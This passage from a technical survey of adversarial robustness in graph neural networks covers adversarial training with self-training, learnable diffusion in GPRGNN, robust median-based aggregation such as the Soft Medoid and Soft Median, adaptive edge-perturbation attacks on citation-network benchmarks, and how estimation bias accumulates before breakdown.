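It is perfectly robust and has lost no accuracy.

This is also the best possible result of adversarial training if the goal is to minimise errors under attack. An attacker is always free to change nothing, so every model $g$ has $E_{\text{adv}}(g)\ge E(g)$. If $f$ has the lowest possible error on the clean graph, then

$$E_{\text{adv}}(\tilde f) = E(f) \le E(g) \le E_{\text{adv}}(g),$$

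and no other model can do better under attack.

Even an attacker who could check every possible set of edges would find that none does any damage, yet the model has not learned to tell genuine edges from false ones. If a new paper joins the citation network, the stored graph does not contain its citations, so the defence cannot help. Inductive tests avoid this problem because the test nodes and their edges are new to the model.

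A neural network can find much the same solution without an explicit copy of the graph. Gosch and colleagues combined self-training with adversarial training on GPRGNN, a flexible model described below, and let the training attacker change as many edges as the graph contained. On the Cora citation network, the model classified 82.0% of the test nodes correctly before any attack, and between 80.6% and 81.7% after the evaluation attacks changed the same number of edges. On Cora-ML, its accuracy never fell below 80.9%.

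A model can withstand so many changes only if it largely ignores the edges, as an MLP does. But an ordinary MLP reached just 65% accuracy in Hou and colleagues' tests on a version of Cora ML. GPRGNN did much better because it had memorised the pseudo-label for each test node's features.

A GCN trained in the same way lost accuracy quickly under attack, because its fixed aggregation cannot exclude a node's neighbours. Earlier researchers had mostly used models with fixed aggregation, which made the flaw hard to notice. When Gosch and colleagues tested self-training and adversarial training separately on a GCN, self-training alone accounted for most of the robustness. Adding adversarial training helped only slightly, and adversarial training alone sometimes made the model less robust.

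The evasion tests by Mujkanovic and colleagues also changed the graph on which the models had trained. Memorising that graph makes a defence look better, but most of the defences still failed, so this does not undermine their main finding. Memorisation matters more when a defence passes such a test.

### Learnable diffusion

Gosch and colleagues argued that adversarial training had also disappointed because models such as the GCN could not adjust how they use the graph. They turned to learnable diffusion, in which training determines how much weight information from different distances receives. GPRGNN first applies an MLP to each node's features and then computes

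$$Z = \sum_{k=0}^{10}\gamma_k\,\hat{A}^k H, \qquad H = \text{MLP}(X).$$

The matrix $\hat{A}$ is the same as in a GCN, and multiplying by it $k$ times spreads information over up to $k$ edges. Training fits the coefficients $\gamma_k$ together with the weights of the MLP. If $\gamma_0=1$ and the others are zero, the model is just an MLP and doesn't use the graph. Other coefficients can give more weight to near or distant nodes, or subtract the features of neighbours instead of adding them.

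Because of this flexibility, the learned coefficients show how adversarial training has changed a model. After training with only a global budget, the coefficients for zero and two steps dominated, and those for odd numbers of steps were close to zero. Two steps can lead from a node to its neighbour and back, so the dominant coefficients mostly carry the node's own information. Training had therefore protected GPRGNN against attacks by making it use little of the graph.

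Gosch and colleagues attributed this to unrealistic attacks in training, since an attacker with a global budget can rewire a node's whole neighbourhood. They therefore designed LR-BCD, a version of PR-BCD that also limits the changes at each node. For most graphs, they set this limit to half the node's degree, rounded down. LR-BCD considers candidate edges from highest to lowest value and accepts each one only if it stays within both nodes' limits and the global budget. After training against LR-BCD, GPRGNN used much more of the graph's structure.

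Rounding down makes the limit strict for small neighbourhoods. An attacker can change one edge at a node with two or three neighbours and none at a node with one neighbour. Most nodes in Cora-ML have fewer than three neighbours, so accuracy under LR-BCD is not comparable with accuracy under a purely global budget.

### How much robustness remained

In the inductive experiments, Gosch and colleagues trained on a graph without the validation and test nodes, using 20 labelled nodes per class. They then added the test nodes, which made up a tenth of the graph, and ran the attack. Self-training no longer caused a leak, because the pseudo-labels covered only nodes in the training graph.

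The table shows percentage accuracy on Cora-ML, averaged over three random splits. The attack is PR-BCD with a global budget, run directly on each model. The adversarially trained models also used self-training.

| Model | Training | No attack | 10% of edges | 25% of edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Standard | 82.5 | 57.4 | 38.0 |
| GCN | Self-training | 83.2 | 61.3 | 44.3 |
| GCN | Adversarial | 83.0 | 60.9 | 44.7 |
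| GPRGNN | Standard | 83.5 | 61.9 | 46.6 |
| GPRGNN | Self-training | 84.6 | 67.3 | 54.9 |
| GPRGNN | Adversarial | 82.5 | 73.5 | 69.0 |

Adversarial training adds almost nothing to self-training for the GCN, but it adds 14 points for GPRGNN at the largest budget. This is on top of about nine points from the flexible architecture and eight from self-training. SoftMedian, the strongest earlier defence in the comparison, reached 55.4% at this budget, about the same as GPRGNN with self-training alone.

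Results on other graphs were similar, though the gains varied. On Citeseer, the accuracy of a GPRGNN trained against LR-BCD fell only from 73.7% to 70.1% when LR-BCD changed a quarter of the edges, while the standard GCN's fell from 72.0% to 45.3%. On PubMed, adversarial training with self-training raised GPRGNN's accuracy under a global attack of that size from 42.7% to 68.8%. On WikiCS, a network of linked Wikipedia articles, accuracy rose only from 50.0% to 54.1%.

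These gains carry over to new nodes, but they may not come from better use of the edges. Self-training gives a model thousands of extra examples connecting features to classes, which even an MLP could learn from. The main comparisons do not include an MLP trained on the same pseudo-labels, which would show how much the robust models still gain from the graph.

Gosch and colleagues also computed robustness certificates, which a weak attack search cannot inflate. On Cora-ML, they certified correct predictions against three added edges for 79.0% of test nodes with the adversarially trained GPRGNN, 47.4% with the standard GPRGNN and 8.8% with the GCN. These figures are for a majority vote over many randomly altered graphs, in which 60% of the edges are deleted and 1% of the unlinked pairs are linked. A typical node in Cora-ML then keeps about two of its own neighbours and gains roughly 28 random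 ones. A model that relies mainly on each node's own features will do well under these conditions, so the certificates do not show how much the model uses the graph.

The results were weakest on the much larger arXiv citation network. All its training nodes have labels, so self-training is not possible. Adversarial training raised GPRGNN's accuracy from 52.3% to 53.5% when LR-BCD changed 10% of the edges. When PR-BCD changed the same share, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 50.3% to 48.4%, or to 44.4% if the model had trained against PR-BCD itself. Gosch and colleagues think the graph's different structure is the most likely reason. The lack of pseudo-labels may also have contributed, though on the smaller graphs adversarial training helped GPRGNN much more than self-training did.

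### Later evidence

Foth and colleagues found that adversarial training also made graph transformers substantially more robust, and that these flexible models could benefit from it more than classic GNNs. This supports the argument that a fixed aggregation step had made adversarial training less effective. But evidence from a wider range of graphs is still limited, and *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes adversarial training as largely confined to specific datasets and types of GNN.

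Akhondzadeh and colleagues adopted the inductive setting because of the memorisation result. Their attacks suggest that the earlier robustness figures were too high. EvA did more damage than PR-BCD to a GCN trained against PR-BCD. Training against EvA made models only slightly more robust.

EvA also targeted the certificates of an adversarially trained GPRGNN on Cora ML. Changing 5% of the edges reduced the share of nodes with certified correct predictions below the accuracy of an MLP. The majority vote's accuracy stayed the same, so a defender who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the attack.

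## Robust aggregation: replacing the average with a median

A GCN cannot exclude a misleading neighbour, because its aggregation step is a fixed weighted average. Robust aggregation replaces that average with something closer to a median. The idea comes from robust statistics, which studies how to estimate a typical value when some of the data are wrong. A single extreme input can move an average arbitrarily far, but moving a median that far requires corrupting about half the inputs.

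The earlier worked example shows the difference. The target paper and its three neighbours have scores of 1, 2, 1 and 0, and a positive result means "theory". Leaving out the degree-based scaling factors, the results are:

| Papers the attacker links to the target | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Two with a score of −3 | −0.33 | 0.5 |
| Two with a score of −300 | −99.33 | 0.5 |
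| Four with a score of −3 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Four with a score of −300 | −149.5 | −150 |

With two bad neighbours, the median stays at 0.5 however extreme their scores are. With four bad neighbours, half of the eight inputs are bad, and the median fails as badly as the average.

### The breakdown point

Statisticians measure this resistance with the breakdown point, the smallest share of inputs that an attacker must replace to move an estimate arbitrarily far. For an estimator $t$ and a set $X$ of $n$ inputs, it is

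$$\epsilon^*(t,X) = \min_{1\le m\le n}\left\{\frac{m}{n} : \sup_{\tilde X_m}\lVert t(X)-t(\tilde X_m)\rVert = \infty\right\},$$

where $\tilde X_m$ is any version of $X$ with $m$ inputs replaced. An average has a breakdown point of $1/n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows. A median has a breakdown point of $\lfloor (n+1)/2\rfloor/n$, or about one half. No estimator that moves along with the data can do better, because once half the inputs are bad, nothing in the data shows which half is genuine.

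A node with $d$ neighbours has $d+1$ inputs, counting itself. If all inputs have equal weight, an attacker needs at least $d+1$ edge changes to make the bad inputs at that node as numerous as the genuine ones, whether each change adds a bad edge or deletes a genuine one. That is five changes for a typical Cora ML paper with four neighbours, and two for a paper with one neighbour.

A high breakdown point guarantees only that the shift is finite while bad inputs are a minority, and a finite shift can still change a prediction. In the example, three of the seven inputs are papers with a score of −3, and they move the median from 1 to 0, exactly on the decision boundary. The definition also counts every original neighbour as good, but about a fifth of the edges in Cora ML join papers on different topics, and those neighbours already help the attacker.

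The breakdown point also makes the average look worse than it is, because an edge attacker has to choose from the nodes in the graph and cannot invent a paper with a score of −300. Geisler and colleagues acknowledged this in 2020 and treated unlimited outliers as a worst case. In 2021 they wrote that the best possible breakdown point does not prove adversarial robustness, and that the defence could itself give a false sense of robustness.

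Accuracy can therefore fall long before the breakdown point. Hou and colleagues tested SoftMedian, a defence described below, by letting an attacker change as many edges as the target node had. That is too few to make bad inputs outnumber genuine ones at the target itself, but accuracy on the targets still fell from 80.0% to 46.7%.

### The Soft Medoid

A neural network needs an aggregation step that is fast and has useful gradients. In 2020, Geisler and colleagues tried several established robust estimators and found them unsuitable. A differentiable median took too long to compute in every layer. Estimators designed for high-dimensional data failed to filter out many adversarial edges, perhaps because nodes have too few neighbours.

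They instead started from the medoid, which is the input with the smallest total distance to all the others. Choosing a single input gives poor gradients, so their Soft Medoid takes a weighted average in which central inputs count most:

$$t_{\text{SM}}(X)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i x_i,\qquad s_i=\frac{\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_j\lVert x_j-x_i\rVert\right)}{\sum_q\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_j\lVert x_j-x_q\rVert\right)}.$$

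The temperature $T$ controls how sharply the weights favour central inputs. As $T$ approaches zero, the formula gives the medoid, and as $T$ grows without limit, it gives the ordinary average. In the worked example with two bad neighbours at −3, the total distances are 10 for the inputs at 0 and 1, 14 for the input at 2, and 16 for each bad neighbour. The temperature then determines the outcome:

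| Temperature | Combined weight of the two bad neighbours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 7.7% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 23.0% | 0.01 |
| Infinite | 33.3% | −0.33 |

To use this in a GCN, Geisler and colleagues multiply each weight $s_i$ by the neighbour's usual scaling factor, which they also use to weight the distances. They then rescale the products to add up to the same total as the original scaling factors. At an infinite temperature, the model is an ordinary GCN.

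#### What the theorem guarantees

Geisler and colleagues proved that the Soft Medoid has the same breakdown point as the median at every finite temperature. This is surprising, since a very high temperature makes it almost an average. A simplified case shows why it holds:

1. Put $n_c$ clean inputs at zero and $n_b$ bad inputs together at a distance $p$.
2. The total distance is $n_b p$ for a clean input and $n_c p$ for a bad one.
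3. The weight of a bad input relative to a clean one is therefore $\exp\left(-(n_c-n_b)\,p/T\right)$.
4. If clean inputs are in the majority, this weight shrinks exponentially as $p$ grows. The influence of a bad input is roughly its weight times $p$, which goes to zero.

Very distant outliers are therefore harmless, and the attacker does the most damage with outliers at a moderate distance. In this simplified case, the largest possible shift is proportional to the temperature $T$. With four clean inputs and two bad ones, it is about 0.08 at $T = 1$ and 3.9 at $T = 50$. The theorem covers both shifts because they are finite, but only the first guarantee would be much use to a classifier whose scores differ by one or two.

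The theorem also implies that each layer's aggregated vectors can shift only by a finite amount as long as the bad neighbours have less total weight than the clean ones. Geisler and colleagues did not calculate that limit, so the theorem alone cannot certify a prediction.

#### More neighbours through diffusion

Most nodes in a citation graph have few neighbours, so a few new edges can outnumber them. Geisler and colleagues therefore combined the Soft Medoid with graph diffusion convolution (GDC). GDC uses a random walk that starts at a node, moves along edges and returns to the start with a fixed probability at each step, here 15%. It links the starting node to the nodes the walk visits most often and weights each link by how often the walk visits. For Cora ML, they kept the 64 links with the largest weights for each node, which also limited the number of distances to compute.

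#### Certified results

The main evidence in the 2020 work comes from certificates based on randomised smoothing, the majority vote over randomly altered graphs described earlier. Geisler and colleagues calculated the share of nodes with certified correct predictions for every combination of added and deleted edges, and added these shares up into a total score. The table shows this score for Cora ML, with the average number of changes certified for each correctly classified node:

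| Model | Total score | Added edges | Deleted edges | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 1.84 | 0.25 | 5.37 | 82.3% |
| GCN with GDC | 1.98 | 0.25 | 5.25 | 83.5% |
| Jaccard-GCN | 0.86 | 0.02 | 5.43 | 77.5% |
| SVD-GCN | 0.84 | 0.11 | 3.14 | 77.2% |
| Soft Medoid, $T=50$, no GDC | 1.86 | 0.25 | 5.41 | 82.3% |
| Medoid with GDC | 4.05 | 0.73 | 6.28 | 72.4% |
| Soft Medoid with GDC, $T=1$ | 4.31 | 0.66 | 5.70 | 82.3% |
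| Soft Medoid with GDC, $T=0.2$ | 5.60 | 0.89 | 6.31 | 77.0% |

The Soft Medoid with a temperature of 50 has the best possible breakdown point, but its certified robustness is almost the same as a GCN's. Diffusion alone also adds little, but combining it with a low temperature triples the total score. On Citeseer, the corresponding score rises from 1.24 to 4.69, while clean accuracy falls by less than one point. The gains are greatest for nodes with few neighbours, which score up to eight times as high as with the GCN.

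Lowering the temperature made the Soft Medoid more robust but less accurate, and below about 0.2 robustness also declined, probably because the output then depended on only one input. Even the best version withstood less than one added edge on average. The certificates apply to the majority vote, not to the model run once on the given graph. Geisler and colleagues also found that models that were more robust to edge changes were less robust to changes in the papers' words.

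They also tested the model itself with attacks transferred from a GCN. The model outperformed every other defence by a clear margin when the attacks changed many edges, but these attacks were not adapted to the new aggregation.

### The Soft Median

The Soft Medoid compares every neighbour with every other, so its cost grows with the square of their number. In 2021, Geisler and colleagues introduced a cheaper version for large graphs. The Soft Median first takes the ordinary median $\bar x$ of each feature separately and then weights each neighbour by its distance from that point:

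$$\mu(X)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i x_i,\qquad s_i=\frac{\exp\left(-\lVert\bar x-x_i\rVert/(T\sqrt{d})\right)}{\sum_q\exp\left(-\lVert\bar x-x_q\rVert/(T\sqrt{d})\right)}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, and $\sqrt{d}$ compensates for distances growing with $d$. The result approaches the input closest to $\bar x$ as the temperature approaches zero, and is again the average at an infinite temperature. Geisler and colleagues proved the same breakdown point of about one half for every finite temperature. Mujkanovic and colleagues later attacked the version with diffusion, called Soft-Median-GDC.

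Geisler and colleagues also measured how far an attack moved the aggregated vectors inside the network. When PGD changed a quarter of the edges, the vectors moved about 20% less with the Soft Median than with a GCN's weighted sum. That is a smaller reduction than one might expect from the two methods' breakdown points.

The main comparison, on Cora-ML, used attacks that were computed on a GCN and then transferred to the other models. Each attack changed 10% of the edges. Under PR-BCD, the GCN's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 64.5%, while Soft-Median-GDC's fell from 82.4% to 75.2%. An undefended model with GDC reached 67.4%, so most of the gain came from the new aggregation. The Soft Medoid did about as well, with 76.1%, but needed much more memory.

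The Soft Median also worked with PPRGo, a GNN for very large graphs that aggregates only once, using weights from random walks like those in GDC. Geisler and colleagues derived gradients through these weights, so the attacker needed no substitute model. On the graph of 111 million papers, a local attack with a budget of a quarter of the target's degree succeeded about 90% of the time against ordinary PPRGo and 30% against the version with the Soft Median.

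### Aggregation as a smoothing problem

TWIRLS and ElasticGNN, both from 2021, resist outliers without computing a median explicitly. Their layers are designed to carry out the steps of solving a minimisation problem. An MLP first gives each node $u$ a vector $h_u^{(0)}$ based on its own features. The problem is then to find new vectors $h_u$ that stay close to the originals but differ little between linked nodes.

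As Hou and colleagues present it, the default version of TWIRLS minimises

$$\sum_{u}\lVert\tilde h_u-\tilde h_u^{(0)}\rVert_2^2+2\lambda\sum_{(u,v)\in E}\lVert\tilde h_u-\tilde h_v\rVert_2,\qquad \tilde h_u=\frac{h_u}{\sqrt{1+\lambda d_u}},$$

where $E$ is the set of edges, $d_u$ the degree of node $u$, and $\lambda$ the strength of the smoothing. ElasticGNN minimises

$$\frac12\sum_u\lVert h_u-h_u^{(0)}\rVert_2^2+\lambda_1\sum_{(u,v)\in E}\left\lVert\frac{h_u}{\sqrt{d_u}}-\frac{h_v}{\sqrt{d_v}}\right\rVert_p+\lambda_2\sum_{(u,v)\in E}\left\lVert\frac{h_u}{\sqrt{d_u}}-\frac{h_v}{\sqrt{d_v}}\right\rVert_2^2.$$

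With $p=1$, the middle term adds up the absolute differences over all features. With $p=2$, it uses the unsquared Euclidean length of the difference vector. In both cases, doubling the difference vector doubles the penalty, and Hou and colleagues call both L1-based. In the last term, doubling a difference quadruples the penalty.

### One problem behind several designs

Hou and colleagues argue that SoftMedian, TWIRLS and ElasticGNN approximately solve the same L1-based problem, while a GCN solves the squared version.

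**The GCN and squared differences.** Take the sum of squared differences

$$\sum_{(u,v)\in E}\left\lVert\frac{h_u}{\sqrt{d_u}}-\frac{h_v}{\sqrt{d_v}}\right\rVert_2^2.$$

Its gradient with respect to $h_u$ is

$$2\left(h_u-\sum_{v\in N(u)}\frac{h_v}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}}\right).$$

A gradient step of size one half replaces $h_u$ with $\sum_v h_v/\sqrt{d_u d_v}$. This is the GCN's aggregation formula once each node also counts as its own neighbour.

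For a single node with fixed neighbours and no scaling, the average is the value of $z$ that minimises $\sum_j (z-x_j)^2$. Each input pulls on $z$ in proportion to its distance, so an outlier pulls hardest. Replacing the squares with absolute values gives $\sum_j |z-x_j|$, which the median minimises. Every input then pulls equally hard, so $z$ settles where as many inputs lie on one side as on the other.

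**SoftMedian.** Setting each feature of $h_u$ to its median over the neighbours $v$ minimises $\sum_{v}\lVert h_u-h_v\rVert_1$. SoftMedian approximates this median, so it resembles ElasticGNN with $p=1$ and $\lambda_2=0$. The Soft Medoid uses the Euclidean length of $h_u-h_v$ instead, so it resembles the same model with $p=2$.

**TWIRLS.** Setting $p=2$ and $\lambda_2=0$ in ElasticGNN also gives the TWIRLS problem, apart from the scaling by degree. TWIRLS solves it by repeatedly turning it into a squared problem with weights, using the identity

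$$\lVert h_u-h_v\rVert_2=w_{uv}\lVert h_u-h_v\rVert_2^2,\qquad w_{uv}=\frac{1}{\lVert h_u-h_v\rVert_2}.$$

The method calculates the weights from the current vectors, takes a weighted average and can then repeat both steps. In the worked example, a neighbour at −3 is four units from the target's own score of 1 and gets a weight of 1/4, while a neighbour at 0 is one unit away and gets a weight of 1. Weight times distance is 1 for both, so the outlier pulls no harder than the genuine neighbour.

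#### Where the equivalence is approximate

The models differ in several details that this argument leaves out:

- Degree normalisation. TWIRLS divides by $\sqrt{1+\lambda d_u}$ and ElasticGNN by $\sqrt{d_u}$, while the median problem has no such factor.
- The original vectors. TWIRLS and ElasticGNN penalise moving away from $h_u^{(0)}$. The median problem has no such penalty, although SoftMedian does include the node itself among the inputs.
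- The solver. TWIRLS reweights, ElasticGNN uses a different iterative algorithm, and SoftMedian takes one weighted average per layer. SoftMedian's weights fall exponentially with distance, so a very distant neighbour has almost no direct pull, but it still shifts the median from which the model measures distances.
- The number of steps. TWIRLS recalculates its weights in only one layer and does not always reach the L1 solution. A GCN also stops early. On a connected graph, fully minimising its squared differences would make all the scaled vectors identical and erase the differences between classes.

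#### Evidence for the shared problem

Hou and colleagues support the argument with the similar accuracy of these models under attack. They also built a model that works on the L1 problem directly, with ten aggregation steps. The table shows the percentage of targets classified correctly on Cora ML under adaptive local attacks, with budgets as a share of the target's degree:

| Model | 20% | 50% | 100% |
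|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 40.7 | 12.0 | 2.7 |
| SoftMedian | 72.7 | 62.7 | 46.7 |
| TWIRLS | 71.3 | 60.7 | 36.0 |
| Direct L1 model | 72.7 | 62.7 | 53.3 |
| GARNET | 70.9 | 61.9 | 42.7 |
| HANG | 71.2 | 60.1 | 39.5 |

Similar accuracy is weak evidence that models share a mechanism. At the two smaller budgets, the three L1-based models are within two points of each other in accuracy. GARNET, which learns a low-rank version of the graph, is just as close to them, and HANG, whose layers follow equations from physics, is within three points. Hou and colleagues do not count either GARNET or HANG as L1-based.

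Transferred attacks provide better evidence. The attacks that did the most damage to L1-based models were generally designed for other L1-based models, which suggests that these models share weaknesses. TWIRLS was an exception, which Hou and colleagues attribute to its single reweighting layer. The evidence for ElasticGNN is more limited, because the researchers did not know how to attack it adaptively and tested it only with graphs altered to fool other models.

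### Attacking Soft-Median-GDC

The Soft Median poses a problem for gradient attacks because it calculates distances, and the weights based on them, only for nodes that are already neighbours. A pair of nodes without an edge has no weight, so the gradient cannot show whether adding the edge would help the attacker. Since most successful attacks add edges, an unmodified gradient attack would miss most of the useful changes.

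To give every possible edge a gradient during the search, Mujkanovic and colleagues calculated the distance from each node's median to every node in the graph, which changed the weights somewhat. They also left out the step that keeps only the 64 strongest links after diffusion, since it blocks the gradients of all the others. They started PGD from edges that had damaged a GCN for evasion, but had to start Meta-PGD from edges that had damaged ProGNN for poisoning.

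These attacks lowered the estimate of the defence's robustness further than Geisler and colleagues' own direct attacks had in 2021, but did not eliminate its advantage over a GCN. Hou and colleagues' later measurements show how much remained. The table gives each model's lead over the GCN on Cora ML, in percentage points, when a global attack changes 10% of the edges:

| Model | Attack transferred from a GCN | Adaptive attack |
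|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | 3.5 | −1.3 |
| GRAND | 5.8 | 1.1 |
| GNNGuard | 7.5 | 0.6 |
| TWIRLS | 9.1 | 3.3 |
| Direct L1 model | 9.1 | 4.7 |
| SoftMedian | 8.4 | 5.9 |

GNNGuard looks almost as good as SoftMedian under transferred attacks, but under adaptive attacks it loses nearly all of its lead, while SoftMedian keeps about 70% of its own. SoftMedian also led on the much larger arXiv network, with 50.1% accuracy to the GCN's 41.8% when PR-BCD changed 10% of the edges.

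Some of SoftMedian's remaining lead may be due to weaker attacks. Mujkanovic and colleagues did not run Greedy Brute Force, their most effective local attack overall, on Soft-Median-GDC, because recalculating the diffusion for every candidate edge would have taken too long.

The edges that worked against Soft-Median-GDC joined nodes of the same class more often than those that worked against a GCN, and more of the changes were deletions. In local attacks, but not global ones, the new neighbours also had features more similar to the target's, presumably because the aggregation gives outliers little weight. Mujkanovic and colleagues suggest that an attacker who can add many edges has less need to avoid outliers, because the new edges change what counts as an outlier.

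## Estimation bias: how small shifts add up

SoftMedian and TWIRLS withstand adaptive attacks better than most defences, but their accuracy still falls far below that of an MLP when the attack budget is large enough. Hou and colleagues attribute this decline to estimation bias, the systematic shift that adversarial neighbours cause in a node's aggregated features. Each adversarial neighbour shifts the features only slightly, but the shifts add up because they are in the same direction.

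### Bias, variance and breakdown

Aggregation is a form of estimation. The neighbours' features are noisy measurements of some typical value $\mu$, and the aggregated value $\hat\mu$ is the estimate. Its average squared error has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\mu-\mu)^2\big]=\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu]-\mu\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu).$$

The first part is the squared bias, where bias is how far off the estimate is on average. The second is the variance, the scatter that comes from chance differences between neighbours. This bias is different from the constant, also called a bias, that many neural network layers add to their output.

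More neighbours reduce the variance but not necessarily the bias. *Higher order asymptotics for the MSE of the sample median* (2010) analyses a median of $n$ inputs when a small share $\epsilon$ of them is bad. To a first approximation, the largest possible mean squared error is

$$\frac{1}{4nf_0^2}+\frac{\epsilon^2}{4f_0^2},$$

where $f_0$ is the density of the clean inputs at their median. The first term is the variance, which halves when $n$ doubles. The second is the squared bias, which stays the same. A node with many neighbours is therefore no safer from this bias if the number of bad neighbours grows in proportion. Mujkanovic and colleagues found something similar in local attacks. A budget of 100% of the target's degree fooled about the same fraction of nodes with one neighbour as of nodes with five.

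Bias also differs from breakdown. The breakdown point gives no information about how large the bias is at smaller shares of bad inputs. For that, statisticians use the maximum-bias curve, which Geisler and colleagues defined in 2020 as

$$B(\epsilon)=\sup_{H}\big\lVert t(D)-t\big((1-\epsilon)D+\epsilon H\big)\big\rVert.$$

Here $t$ is the estimator, $D$ is the distribution of clean inputs, and $H$ is any distribution the attacker chooses. *Robust Estimation and Inference with Categorical Data* (2024) contrasts this curve with another common measure, the influence function, which covers only an infinitesimal share of bad inputs.

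The curve is easy to work out for the median of normally distributed inputs. The attacker does most damage by putting every bad input far out on one side. The median then moves to the point $z$ where $(1-\epsilon)\,\Phi(z)=\tfrac12$, with $\Phi(z)$ the share of clean inputs below $z$. For data with several dimensions, *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings* (2025) gives a formula for Tukey's median, one of several ways to generalise the median. The table shows both, in standard deviations of the clean inputs:

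| Share of bad inputs | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary median | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 1.34 |
| Tukey's median | 0.28 | 0.67 | 1.47 | Infinite | Infinite |

With 40% bad inputs, the ordinary median is still below its breakdown point but has moved by almost one standard deviation. The shift grows faster than the share of bad inputs, becoming about seven times as large when the share rises from 10% to 40%.

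### Soft-thresholding and the constant pull

Hou and colleagues trace the bias to a known property of L1 penalties. Suppose a statistician has a noisy measurement $\beta$ and wants to treat small values as noise. One way is to choose the $b$ that minimises

$$\tfrac12(b-\beta)^2+\lambda|b|.$$

The solution is the soft-thresholding function

$$S_\lambda(\beta)=\mathrm{sign}(\beta)\,\max(|\beta|-\lambda,\,0),$$

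which sets small values to zero and moves all others towards zero by $\lambda$. With $\lambda=1$, a measurement of 0.6 becomes 0, 3 becomes 2 and 100 becomes 99. A squared penalty, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}b^2$, would halve all three. The L1 penalty distorts large values much less, but it still subtracts the full $\lambda$ from a measurement of 100, which is clearly not noise. Large estimates are therefore always too small by a constant amount.

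In a graph, the penalty applies to the difference between linked nodes. Take a node with an original value of $x_0$ and one neighbour fixed at $a$. The node's new value $z$ minimises

$$\tfrac12(z-x_0)^2+\lambda|z-a|.$$

This is the same problem with $b=z-a$ and $\beta=x_0-a$. If the gap is larger than $\lambda$, the node moves towards its neighbour by exactly $\lambda$, whether the neighbour is 8 or 8,000 units away. If an attacker adds $k$ distant neighbours on the same side, the node moves by $k\lambda$, unless it reaches them first or genuine neighbours pull it back.

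An L1 penalty limits the pull of a distant neighbour but never reduces it to zero. This describes TWIRLS better than SoftMedian, because a distant neighbour affects SoftMedian mainly by shifting the median.

### A node with five genuine neighbours

Suppose a node's five genuine neighbours have the values −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, so that both their mean and their median are 0. An attacker adds neighbours with a value of 8:

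| Neighbours added | Share of bad neighbours | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 17% | 1.33 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 29% | 2.29 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 38% | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 44% | 3.56 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 50% | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| 6 | 55% | 4.36 | 8.00 |

Each of the first four added neighbours moves the median by 0.25, and would move it just as far if its value were 8,000. Each one puts another value to the right of the median, so the median has to move right, past genuine neighbours, until there are equal numbers on both sides again.

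The fifth bad neighbour makes the two groups equal in size. Any value from 1 to 8 is then a median, and the midpoint is 4.5. With a sixth, the bad neighbours are in the majority and the median is 8.

The prediction can fail in two ways in this example. If the classifier's decision boundary is at 0.6, three bad neighbours add enough bias to change the prediction, although the median has not broken down. If the boundary is at 3, accumulated bias is never enough, and the prediction changes only when the attacker has added as many neighbours as there were originally.

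### Evidence for accumulated bias

Hou and colleagues illustrated the effect with artificial data in two dimensions. They drew clean points around (0, 0) with a variance of 1 and outliers around (8, 8) with a variance of 0.5. The outliers made up 15%, 30% or 45% of the points. The researchers then compared the ordinary average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the others, which is the L1-based estimate. The geometric median stayed much closer to the centre of the clean points, but moved further away as the share of outliers rose. For very large samples from these distributions, the shifts work out at about:

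| Share of outliers | 15% | 30% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.70 | 3.39 | 5.09 |
| Geometric median | 0.28 | 0.73 | 1.84 |

Tripling the share of outliers triples the average's shift but makes the geometric median's shift more than six times as large. Each outlier's pull on the median is constant, but the clean points are sparser away from the centre, so the median has to move increasingly far to pass enough of them to balance the extra pull.

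The simulation confirms that an L1-based estimate is biased well before breakdown. It does not show that attacks on graphs work this way, because Hou and colleagues chose to put the outliers in a tight cluster far from the clean points.

They also measured the shift inside trained models. If $f_i$ is node $i$'s aggregated vector on the clean graph and $f_i^\star$ the one on the attacked graph, their measure is

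$$\sum_i\lVert f_i-f_i^\star\rVert_2^2.$$

In the L1-based model, this sum grew with the attack budget, as expected if bias accumulates. But a few nodes with mostly bad neighbours could produce the same total as small shifts at many nodes. Squaring the differences also removes their direction, so the measure cannot distinguish a systematic shift from random changes.

Hou and colleagues also count the fall in accuracy as evidence of bias, although the bias is meant to explain that fall. The table shows the percentage of Cora ML targets classified correctly under adaptive local attacks. The first row gives the share of bad inputs at a target with ten neighbours, counting the target as one of its own inputs and assuming that every change adds an edge to the target.

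| Budget, as a share of degree | 0% | 20% | 50% | 100% | 150% | 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad inputs at the target | 0% | 15% | 31% | 48% | 58% | 65% |
| SoftMedian | 80.0 | 72.7 | 62.7 | 46.7 | 8.0 | 8.7 |
| TWIRLS | 83.3 | 71.3 | 60.7 | 36.0 | 20.7 | 12.0 |
| Direct L1 model | 84.0 | 72.7 | 62.7 | 53.3 | 22.0 | 14.0 |
| TWIRLS with a threshold | 82.0 | 70.7 | 62.7 | 54.7 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
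| MLP | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 |

The fourth model is a variant of TWIRLS that can exclude neighbours too different from the node. Small differences between the models' results again mean little, because results vary between data splits.

### The collapse beyond a 100% budget

SoftMedian loses 33 points as the budget rises from zero to 100%, and another 39 between 100% and 150%. The difference is larger on Citeseer, where SoftMedian loses 23 points over the first range and 47 over the second.

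SoftMedian's second loss looks more like breakdown than accumulated bias. If the attacker only adds edges to the target, a 100% budget makes half of the target's neighbours adversarial. Because the target itself also counts as an input, the adversarial inputs are just short of a majority at 100%, but they usually have one at 150%. Over the same range, the median in the five-neighbour example jumps from 1 to 8.

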